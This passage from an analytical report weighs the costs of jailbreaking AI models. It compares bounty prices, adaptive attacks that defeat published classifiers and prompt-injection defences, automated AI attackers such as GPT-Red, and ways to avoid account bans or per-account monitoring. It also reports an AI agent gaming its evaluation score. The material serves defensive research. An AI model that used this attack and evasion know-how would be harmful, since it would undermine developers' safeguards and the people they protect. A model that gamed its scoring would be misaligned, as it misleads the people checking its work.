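Whether costs add up depends on how the defences are arranged. If an attacker has to get past an input classifier, a model's refusals and an output classifier, each can add to the cost. If the attacker can choose between several routes, only the cheapest matters. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot costs $5,000 to jailbreak on the shop's website but only $50 in its phone app, where the shop forgot to install the classifiers. Raising the cost on the website to $50,000 wouldn't protect any endings, because attackers could still use the app. Raising the cost in the app to $500 would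 make the endings ten times as expensive to get.

Crowdfense's prices show a similar imbalance in real systems. According to TrendAI, the broker pays much less for flaws in edge devices than for flaws in phones and browsers. Edge devices are the firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the internet. A spy who wants an organisation's files may not need a $5 million phone exploit if a cheaper firewall flaw also gives access to them.

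An AI company's weakest point may also be somewhere other than the chat window. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of a rival's model. An intruder who copied a model's weights could run the model without the company's classifiers or account bans, and tests of jailbreak prompts wouldn't measure the cost of that attack.

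Weakest-link reasoning is compatible with Florêncio and Herley's explanation of why most people escape harm. Internet users far outnumber attackers, so most users never face a determined one. A popular AI model is in the opposite position, since everyone who wants to misuse it can attack the same system. If one of them finds an easy way in, the failure of a thousand others doesn't help much.

### Rewards for jailbreaks

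AI companies' rewards for jailbreaks are small compared with exploit prices. In the early test of Constitutional Classifiers described above, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Apple's top reward is 133 times that amount. OpenAI now pays up to $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional flaw in its ordinary software. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a total of $300,000 in prize money across the whole contest for methods of jailbreaking leading companies' models.

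The difference doesn't show that a phone is 133 times as hard to break into as a chatbot is to jailbreak. Governments compete to buy phone exploits, which can give them a particular person's messages. As far as we can tell, jailbreaks have no comparable market of wealthy buyers, so AI companies don't have to outbid anyone.

Participants spent more than 3,000 hours on Anthropic's challenge, which would have cost over $300,000 at $100 an hour, and the company didn't have to pay the $15,000 top prize. But the unclaimed prize is weak evidence about the cost to break, and the hours participants spent are better evidence. A professional who charges $100 an hour would earn $15,000 in 150 hours of ordinary work, so anyone who expected to need longer had no financial reason to try.

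The bounty programme later produced a more useful result when a participant found a universal jailbreak for the first generation of classifiers. By Schechter's reasoning, whatever Anthropic paid for it is an upper bound on what a criminal would have needed to spend. If nobody claims the reward for the next version, the unclaimed reward gives only a lower bound, which depends on all the assumptions that lower bounds need.

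The assumption that repairs work is especially doubtful for jailbreaks. A programmer can often correct the exact code that causes a flaw, but a developer who trains a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave many similar ones open, as the UK AI Security Institute expects of GPT-5.6. However, the developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, whereas owners of phones and computers may take months to install a patch.

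In a joint 2025 post, *From bugs to bypasses*, the AI Security Institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered how much of this practice AI companies should copy. They broadly welcomed programmes that invite the public to find jailbreaks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after release and encourage people to report problems responsibly. The two agencies advise companies to do their own review and fix known weaknesses before inviting the public. They also recommend a clear definition of success and reports that are easy to reproduce.

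However, they warn that sorting through the reports could be a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They also list unsettled questions, including how much to pay, how public to be, what to do about a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and how to judge a jailbreak's severity without knowing where a customer has deployed the model. Even a company with an excellent bounty programme might not know what the price of a jailbreak means for the risk of harm.

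### Is raising costs all that security does?

Most things that people protect survive because attacking them isn't worth the effort or money. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, and even good encryption only makes an attack take an absurdly long time. Herley points out that if only perfect security counted, most security measures would be worthless, because blocking 99 attacks out of 100 would be no better than blocking none. Some people dismiss AI safeguards because somebody always gets past them, but hardly anything is secure by that standard.

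Apple, for example, says that the only system-level attacks it sees on iPhones outside the laboratory come from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop and affects very few people. That cost helps protect someone whose jealous ex-partner wants to read their phone, even if an intelligence agency could still break in.

But more than one group can end up with an exploit that was expensive to develop. *The Proliferation of DarkSword*, a forum post that quotes Google's security researchers, describes a single iPhone exploit chain that several surveillance companies and suspected state groups have used since at least November 2025 against targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. The chain was presumably expensive to develop, but these groups can't all have developed it from scratch.

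A defender also has to choose what to compare the cost of an attack with. For a thief, that can be the expected loot, since most thieves will stop once they expect to lose money. Schechter and Smith warn that terrorists benefit from the damage itself and may feel they have little to lose if caught. They might keep going as long as they can afford to, so it is better to compare the cost with their resources, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in 1975.

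## How much of a measured gain survives an attacker who adapts?

Developers often test a safeguard with attacks written before it existed. A real attacker can study the safeguard and adapt the attack to it, so beating it may take much less effort than the test suggests. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, years before chatbot jailbreaks became a concern.

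### Broken defences for image classifiers

If someone changes a few pixels in a photo of a cat, an image classifier may label it a dog, even though people can't see any difference. Researchers have proposed many defences against such pictures, and other researchers have broken most of them.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. The papers all claimed to withstand even an attacker who could see inside the classifier. Seven of the defences stopped standard attack software from finding the classifier's weak spots but didn't remove them. With adjusted software, Athalye and colleagues beat six of the seven completely and the other one partly. Four of the classifiers labelled none of the attacked pictures correctly.

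The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked pictures. The stronger one generated new attacks throughout training and still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly. This was the only strong result that held up, and it applied mainly to the kind of pixel changes used in training.

Researchers responded by testing their own defences against adaptive attacks, a practice that went from almost unknown in 2017 to nearly universal by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen recent defences they examined, even though almost all had passed an adaptive test. The original tests had often reused an attack designed for a different defence. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen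 defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to tailor each adaptive attack and that software can't do it alone.

The situation hasn't improved much since. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up, but it works poorly on large models, makes them less accurate on ordinary images, and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack.

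### Why a weak test makes a defence look strong

Suppose 1,000 phrasings would get the bookshop's chatbot to reveal an ending, and the shop knows 50 of them. It trains the chatbot to refuse those 50, then tests it on the same list. The attack success rate falls from 100% to 0%, but the other 950 phrasings still work. A customer whose old phrasing stops working can try another.

Real training usually does better than this, because a model that learns to refuse one phrasing will also refuse similar ones. In most uses of machine learning, a model that handles 95% of new cases is good, but an attacker looks for the other 5%.

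A test can also be too weak to show whether a defence helps. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried a fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, with no added defence and with each of seven defences. The attack never worked, even with no defence, so somebody who tested only a defended version might have credited the defence with a perfect score. An automated search that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and in 47% to 81% with one.

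### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences for language models against adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For example, the success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from the 2% its developers had reported to 96%.

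Only two of the twelve defences were for jailbreaks. The adaptive attacks beat one 98% of the time and the other 100%. The other ten were for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent act against its user. The attacker and the goal are different from those in a jailbreak, but in both cases the question is whether a defence works on new attacks.

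For the prompt-injection defences, we can work out how much of the measured gain survived. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
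| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect against the fixed attack, but against the adaptive search MELON protected 11% of scenarios and PIGuard 29%. PIGuard also raised the median number of queries the search needed by a factor of about three and a half. The true increase is larger, because the median excludes scenarios in which the search stopped without success after 800 queries. Part of PIGuard's gain was therefore real, but the agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks, which few customers would accept.

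MELON relies partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search still succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker lacked that knowledge, compared with 95% when the attacker had it.

These tests favoured the attacker in some ways. Against detectors such as PIGuard, the search could use the detector's confidence that it had caught an attack, which customers normally can't see. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips isn't really secure. That standard is reasonable for a cipher, but needing a day on a cluster could be a useful obstacle if a safeguard is meant to make amateurs give up.

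### Do people or programs adapt better?

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the automated search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who tested only with the search would have missed almost a third of the weaknesses that people found, but the average participant did no better than the search.

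The competition shows how hard it is to measure a defence by how often people's attacks succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without MELON and 0.4% with it, so people needed about 250 submissions per success instead of 9. But on one version of GPT-5, the rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it. With Spotlighting, the rate went up on four of six models, from 28.8% to 43.7% in one case. Different people may have attempted the defended and undefended versions, or participants may have improved by the time they reached the defended one. Either is more likely than Spotlighting having helped attackers that much.

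### Agents and layered safeguards

An earlier study, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern when testing eight defences on agents built from two small open-weight models. With no defence, the original attacks succeeded 56% of the time on one agent and 9% on the other. The best defence cut the 56% success rate to 12%. After the researchers adapted them, the attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against every defence on both agents.

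One of the eight defences, a detector, had flagged 61% of the original attacks. It flagged 1% of the adapted ones on the first agent and 10% on the second. The researchers had full access to the agents and the defences, as an attacker would with open-weight models. Customers of a hosted model have much less access, so these results may exaggerate how easily they could adapt their attacks.

The most secure commercial models have several layers of safeguards. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open copy of such a system, with classifiers checking the model's input and output, and tested it on requests that could lead to catastrophic harm. A non-adaptive attack never succeeded, even with 40 tries at each request, but an attack designed for layered systems succeeded on 71% of requests.

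The protection that layers add depends on what an attacker can learn from a failed attempt. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, but a thief who can feel when each dial is right needs at most 30 tries. In the main test by McKenzie and colleagues, the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request. They say the interface for Claude Opus 4 revealed this at the time. A developer would make the attack harder by returning the same message whichever layer blocks a request.

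That wouldn't remove the problem, though. In another test, the researchers developed the attack on a different system before using it on the target. It still succeeded on 33% of requests, and the target's owner would have seen no failed attempts beforehand.

The copy used small models, which made it weaker than a commercial system in some respects. But it was also stricter, refusing 15% of harmless requests, which McKenzie and colleagues say is too many for most uses. Even so, it fell from a perfect score against non-adaptive attacks to stopping 29% of requests when the attacker adapted, so a perfect score of that kind is weak evidence that a layered system will withstand adaptive attacks.

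### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

None of these studies attacked the full safeguards of a leading company's best model. The UK AI Security Institute came closer with an automated attack on the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, described in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026). The attack's only feedback was whether the system had blocked each message.

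Constitutional Classifiers had a strong record against human attackers. In an earlier public test of one version, participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats with the protected model, and found one fully universal jailbreak. OpenAI's classifier had also been through a bounty programme.

Davies and colleagues scored answers to harmful biology questions by checking for specific technical details. The software that developed the attack hadn't used these questions, so a high score means the jailbreak can be reused on new ones.

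| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 tries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with basic further prompting | 68% | not reported |
| Queries to develop the jailbreak | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Fees for those queries | $330 | $210 |

The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they somewhat overstate what an attacker gets from a typical attempt. Even so, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme. Anthropic and OpenAI both said it was the first automated attack they knew of to succeed against these classifiers, though OpenAI's statement excludes attacks that started from a human-written jailbreak.

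At $100 an hour, the 3,700 hours that people spent would have cost $370,000, more than a thousand times the $330 in fees. The software sent roughly twice as many queries as people had held chats, so almost all of the saving was in human labour.

### What the $330 leaves out

Developing the method took months. As a hypothetical example, two researchers working full-time for four months would spend about 1,300 hours, not so far below the 3,700 hours that people spent on the earlier test. UK AISI's summary of the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The institute withheld some details and didn't release its code. The institute also points out that Anthropic designed its classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, who would struggle to carry out this attack.

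So the development cost in the cost formula here is the months of work to invent the method, or the weeks to reproduce it, plus the $330 to run it against a particular system. If a developer finds and blocks the resulting jailbreak, an attacker who already has the method pays only the $330 again. Tramèr and colleagues' claim that software can't adapt by itself is therefore only half right in this case, because people had to invent the method but the software then did the adapting.

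The software attacked only the classifiers. The researchers got past the model's own refusals with a simple jailbreak written by a person, and they say this was much easier than beating the classifiers.

The most important omission is account bans. The institute used accounts exempt from bans, and the attack triggers a very large number of flags. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the developer banned each account after 100 flags, the attacker would go through 3,300 accounts. At $5 each, these would cost $16,500, fifty times as much as the queries. If every account needed a different person's identity documents, most attackers would have to give up. An attacker who avoided bans by slowing down might need months.

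The institute told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publishing. Both have reproduced it and developed countermeasures, but it isn't clear how well these work. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, tested jailbreaks made with this method on 25 harmful biology requests to three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% got past the latest version of the classifier that Anthropic had deployed, and the models lost less than 5% of their ability. The next most successful jailbreak got 84% past the classifier on two of the models, but those models lost 10% to 14% of their ability.

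These results cover only the classifier. A developer that no longer expects its classifier to catch this attack might instead ban the accounts that carry it out, and the test wouldn't show that. The results do suggest that the classifier hadn't become much better at stopping the attack three months after publication.

### Why $330 and $14,200 can both be right

FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,200 to find. The institute paid $330 and $210 for jailbreaks of other models from the same two companies. Both sets of figures could be right, and they don't show that the price rose more than fortyfold.

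The institute attacked systems from November 2025, and FAR.AI tested newer ones in July 2026. The safeguards may have improved a lot in those eight months, but we can't work out how much from these two numbers.

The attackers also differ. FAR.AI's hypothetical attacker draws ready-made combinations at random and never learns from a refusal. Timm and colleagues left adaptive methods out of their test, and named Boundary Point Jailbreaking as an example. The same model could therefore cost more than $14,200 to jailbreak with FAR.AI's method and $330 with the institute's.

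The two amounts also measure different things. The institute's is the query bill for one successful search, while FAR.AI's is a statistical lower bound on the average cost of a search in which nothing had yet succeeded. Query prices differed greatly too. The institute got about 2,000 queries per dollar. FAR.AI doesn't state its price per attempt, but if its bound represents 333 candidates tested on 103 requests each, it covers about 34,000 attempts at roughly 40 cents each. On that assumption, the institute's attack used about 19 times as many queries and still cost far less.

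Finally, FAR.AI and the institute define success differently. FAR.AI requires a jailbreak to work on at least 75% of requests in a domain, while the institute reports the average score of the answers, so an average score of 68% might or might not meet FAR.AI's standard.

Both amounts leave out the attacker's software and the cost of getting banned.

### Which gains last?

Gains that come from blocking known attacks mostly vanish when attackers adapt. This happened to the seven image defences, to most of the twelve defences for language models, and to the detector whose catch rate fell from 61% to between 1% and 10%. Such gains still have some value because they stop people who can only copy an attack from the internet. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for their tests instead of copying them, since they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of the popular ones.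 Even a small change in wording may undo that kind of protection.

GPT-6 Astra's much higher scores on OpenAI's static tests may partly be a gain of this kind, and it would take an adaptive test to find out.

Gains that force an attacker to make many visible attempts seem to last longer. Davies and colleagues also ran their attack on a simple classifier they built by prompting a small OpenAI model. The attack needed 25,000 to 30,000 queries against this classifier and 22 to 32 times as many against the two commercial ones. The ratio is only approximate because the harmful questions were different, but the stronger safeguards still made the attack much longer even though the attacker adapted fully. The increase hardly matters in fees, but it could matter a great deal if the extra queries produce warnings that the developer can act on.

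It matters only if the developer is watching, though. A classifier that judges each message separately can flag a huge number of queries during the search and still let the finished jailbreak through. The institute therefore recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. This monitoring also has weaknesses. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) notes that an attacker with several accounts can get around defences that watch each account separately, and *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) rejects another approach in its title.

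Attackers can also reduce the number of visible attempts by practising on a system of their own, as McKenzie and colleagues did when they reached 33% without querying the target. Skill can reduce the number too. The best participant in the competition needed as few as 50 queries in a scenario, while the automated search was allowed up to 800.

The most useful test would be to repeat the institute's attack on ordinary accounts, with bans and identity checks in force, and count how many accounts it used up. If it used up three, the real cost of the attack would be close to $330. If it used up 3,000, the classifiers would be protecting the model quite well, even though software can beat them.

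## How fast does the cost of attack fall as AI does the work?

People took months to invent Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and software then ran it for $330 in fees. If AI can also invent attacks, attackers can pay for AI work instead of months of human work, and the price of AI work has been falling quickly.

### Which costs can AI take over?

To find a jailbreak, someone has to think of a kind of attack, write many versions of it and judge which answers are useful. AI can now do at least part of each job. It can't easily remove the expense of sending attempts to the target and replacing banned accounts, or the consequences of getting caught, because these depend on the developer.

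Suppose a customer has an AI system write a thousand questions for the bookshop's chatbot and pick out the replies that reveal a book's ending. This saves the customer days of typing and reading, but they still lose as many accounts to the shop's bans as they would without AI.

*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes an automated testing system that treats conversations with the target as a budget. The system stops probing where it isn't making progress and reports the total number of conversations as a cost.

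However, a better attacker may need fewer queries. With the same number of queries, the AI attacker in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) succeeded more often when it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next than when it made every attempt independently.

### AI systems as attackers

In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) tested whether four reasoning models could jailbreak nine other models. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. In each conversation, the attacker received written instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then exchanged ten turns with the target without human help. Three AI judges scored the target's answers, and an attack counted as a success only if it received the highest score, which was for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

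The overall success rate was 97.14%, which the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) repeats in its current version. That rate counts a request as successful if it worked for even one attacker on one target, as 68 of the 70 did. With four attackers and nine targets, each request was tried in 36 conversations.

Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 63 of the 70 requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet to only 2. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 63 requests and Qwen3 235B on 9. Qwen3 often included its plan in its messages to the target, or mixed up its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

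When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than 3 of the 70. Some of the difference must come from the extra turns and attackers. The attackers mostly used strategies that people had listed in their instructions, so AI took over writing the attacks in this study but invented very few of the strategies.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. People who automate their attacks may be more skilled to begin with, so we can't attribute the whole difference to automation.

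GPT-Red, OpenAI's AI attacker, is a stronger example. OpenAI trained it to carry out prompt injections against a varied group of models that were learning to resist them at the same time. On scenarios from a 2025 public competition, an ordinary GPT-5.5 writing a single attack did about as well as the human participants, and GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either. It could reliably break OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5.

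Few attackers could reproduce GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues describe its training as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. During its attacks, GPT-Red often had access to the target's full reasoning and the probabilities behind its words, which customers can't see. So far the defender seems to have benefited most, since OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, which it calls its most robust model yet against prompt injection.

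### Can AI invent attacks?

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents could write new attack algorithms. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a collection of 33 published algorithms, their results and a program for scoring new ones. The agent wrote an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times.

One target was an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent hadn't seen, the best published algorithm fooled the model 48% of the time. The agent's best algorithms from two separate runs fooled it 75% and 80% of the time. Each attack could use up to 3 × 10^17 computing operations, which an A100 chip running at full speed could perform in about 16 minutes.

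The agent also attacked a version of MetaSecAlign, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues had broken. Although the agent developed its algorithm on smaller, unrelated models, the algorithm succeeded in all 50 tests, compared with 82% for the best published algorithm after tuning.

Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting published methods, and new ideas were rare. When the researchers gave the agent only one published algorithm and internet access, it did much worse. The agent therefore relies on published attack research, which it gets for free. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and started to game the score, for example by searching for lucky random starting points, so somebody still had to check its work.

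A later version of the paper reports results for other agents. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as Opus 4.6, and better on a smaller version of MetaSecAlign (92% compared with 84%). An attacker can run an open-weight model privately, where no company can notice what it is doing and cut off access.

These algorithms need access to the target's weights, so they don't work directly on hosted commercial models. But anyone who has the weights can run the whole search without sending the developer any queries, so they don't risk a ban.

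### How much does the attacker's ability matter?

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers wouldn't refuse. In each pair, the attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests, using up to four kinds of attack and up to 25 tries at each request.

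They measured ability by the share of questions a model gets right on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. More able attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more able than the attacker. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, their typical trend is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)] − 0.79

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The logit stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. These are the success rates that the formula gives for some invented scores:

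| Attacker's score | Target scores 75% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 2% |
| 75% | 31% | 6% |
| 90% | 75% | 31% |

If both models improve from 75% to 90%, the success rate stays at 31%. If only the attacker improves, it rises to 75%.

The trend seems to conflict with the UK AI Security Institute's finding that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Panfilov and colleagues found a much closer fit (R² = 0.83), but only after excluding four early Llama models that were far more robust than expected from their scores. These models may have had unusually strict safety training. The institute's data came from human attackers, while Panfilov and colleagues used only AI attackers, all less capable than the best commercial targets.

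General ability is also an imperfect measure of skill at jailbreaking. The survey that repeats the 97% figure describes attack models with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models after being trained specifically to do so. Special training made a big difference for GPT-Red too.

The institute's experts, who use software and had inside access, jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round of testing in 2026, and their software will improve along with the models. Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them, but this might be true only of a person working alone without such software.

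### What can the defender buy?

Making a model larger doesn't reliably protect it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on models with between 8 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on simple classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without safety training, larger models were sometimes harder to fool, but on the spam task one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth its size.

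Adversarial training helped much more, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%. However, when the defender doubled the computing used for this training, the attacker could get the same success rate as before with less than twice as much computing.

Suppose the amount an attacker must spend grows as the defender's spending to the power of 0.6. If the defender spends twice as much, the attacker has to spend about 1.5 times as much. To double the attacker's costs, the defender has to spend about 3.2 times as much.

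The defender trains the model once for all users, whereas the attacks in this study started a new search for every message. A universal jailbreak would remove this advantage for the defender, because the attacker could also do the work once and reuse it. Howe and colleagues also found that the attacker's overall advantage shrank as models got larger, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

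*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) found a similar benefit from size. It measured how much computing a defender needs to reduce one attack's success rate to 10% or less. Defending a model ten times as large took about four times as much computing, but as a share of the computing used for the original training, defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The attacker's effort was fixed, though, so this doesn't show what would happen if attackers also put in more effort.

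As with image classifiers, adversarial training worked best against the kind of attack used in training. Howe and colleagues trained their models on attacks that add text to the end of a message. None of the models became reliably better at resisting text added to the beginning.

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on two early OpenAI reasoning models. On tasks with clear rules, such as doing arithmetic while ignoring planted instructions, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

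In another test, 40 red-teamers tried to get forbidden answers from one of the models at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the doubling from lowest to highest is a rough estimate. When tried at other levels, prompts that had worked at one level succeeded 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

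More reasoning by the target model didn't clearly help when an AI attacker could rephrase harmful requests freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by finding a wording that the model's rules arguably allowed. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between those rules and the software that scored the answers. If they are right, extra computing won't remove the need for clearer rules on such requests.

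Later studies have qualified these results. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that more reasoning helps small open models too, but makes them less robust if the attacker can access it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust, so a developer can't use it as a substitute for safety training.

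### What happens to a $14,200 attack?

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 13 each year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose an attack costs $14,200, the same as FAR.AI's lower bound, and all of that money pays for AI work. If the price of that work falls 13-fold a year, the attack would cost about $1,100 after one year and $84 after two.

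Other ways of measuring the price of AI give very different results. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year, while the list price of the same model fell by only about 10%. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models use more tokens on each task.

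| Measure of the price | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given benchmark score, 13-fold fall | $14,200 | $1,100 | $84 |
| Given performance, 5-fold fall | $14,200 | $2,800 | $570 |
| Adjusted for quality | $14,200 | $6,800 | $3,300 |
| List price of the same model | $14,200 | $12,800 | $11,600 |
| Completed task | $14,200 | $14,200 | $14,200 |

The relevant row depends on what the attacker is buying. FAR.AI calculated its $14,200 from the target developers' own price lists. An attacker who wants to jailbreak a particular model has to query that model, even if a cheaper rival scores just as well on benchmarks. The list-price row is therefore the closest match for FAR.AI's figure. The first three rows are better guides to the cost of the attacker's own AI, which can be any model good enough for the job.

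Most real attacks would involve both kinds of cost. Suppose an attack costs $12,000 for AI to develop and $2,200 for queries and accounts. If only the development cost falls 13-fold a year, the total is about $3,100 after one year and $2,270 after two, and it never falls below $2,200. Once queries and accounts make up nearly all of the cost, the model's developer can do more by banning accounts faster than by making the jailbreak harder to invent.

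The decline also slows over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. An attack that needs the newest AI could therefore become much cheaper within months, while the cost of one that already runs on older models would fall less.

All these calculations assume that the target stays the same. But developers release new models and retrain old ones, so next year's target may require a more capable attacker that costs as much as this year's did. Defenders also benefit from cheaper AI. If Anthropic's full classifier became 13 times cheaper to run, the company could check many more conversations or use a better classifier for the same money.

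### Why an attack cost needs a date

An estimate of the cost of a jailbreak, like one for cracking DES, should include the date and a description of the attacker's tools. FAR.AI's lower bound, for example, applies to July 2026 and to static attacks made with FAR.AI's own software. An attacker with the same budget but a program like GPT-Red might get a very different result on the same day.

Developers also need to repeat their tests when attackers get better tools. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting systems already in use whenever somebody releases a much stronger open-weight model, because anyone could use it to attack them.

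Retesting is most useful if the developer can respond to the results, but a developer who has released a model's weights can't change the copies people have downloaded. In the capability example above, a target that stays at 75% loses 12% of the time to attackers at 60% and 75% of the time to attackers at 90%, and each attacker also gets cheaper to run. The attack cost measured on release day is therefore likely to be the highest such a model will ever have.

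## Can attackers share a jailbreak or switch to a weaker model?

The cost of developing a jailbreak doesn't depend on how many people use it. If one costs $100,000 to develop, a thousand users who split the cost pay $100 each. If the finder posts it online, everyone else gets it for free.

In the cost formula, *F* + *N* · *c*, the $100,000 is *F*, and later users still have to pay *c*, the cost per use. In this invented example, each person uses the jailbreak once:

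| People splitting the development cost | Share of *F* | Total if a use costs $10 | Total if a use costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,010 | $102,000 |
| 10 | $10,000 | $10,010 | $12,000 |
| 1,000 | $100 | $110 | $2,100 |
| Someone who gets it free | $0 | $10 | $2,000 |

For whoever pays to develop the jailbreak, the difference between $10 and $2,000 per use is small next to the development cost, *F*. Someone who gets the jailbreak free pays only the cost per use. If better safeguards doubled *F* to $200,000 but a use still cost $10, that person would still pay $10.

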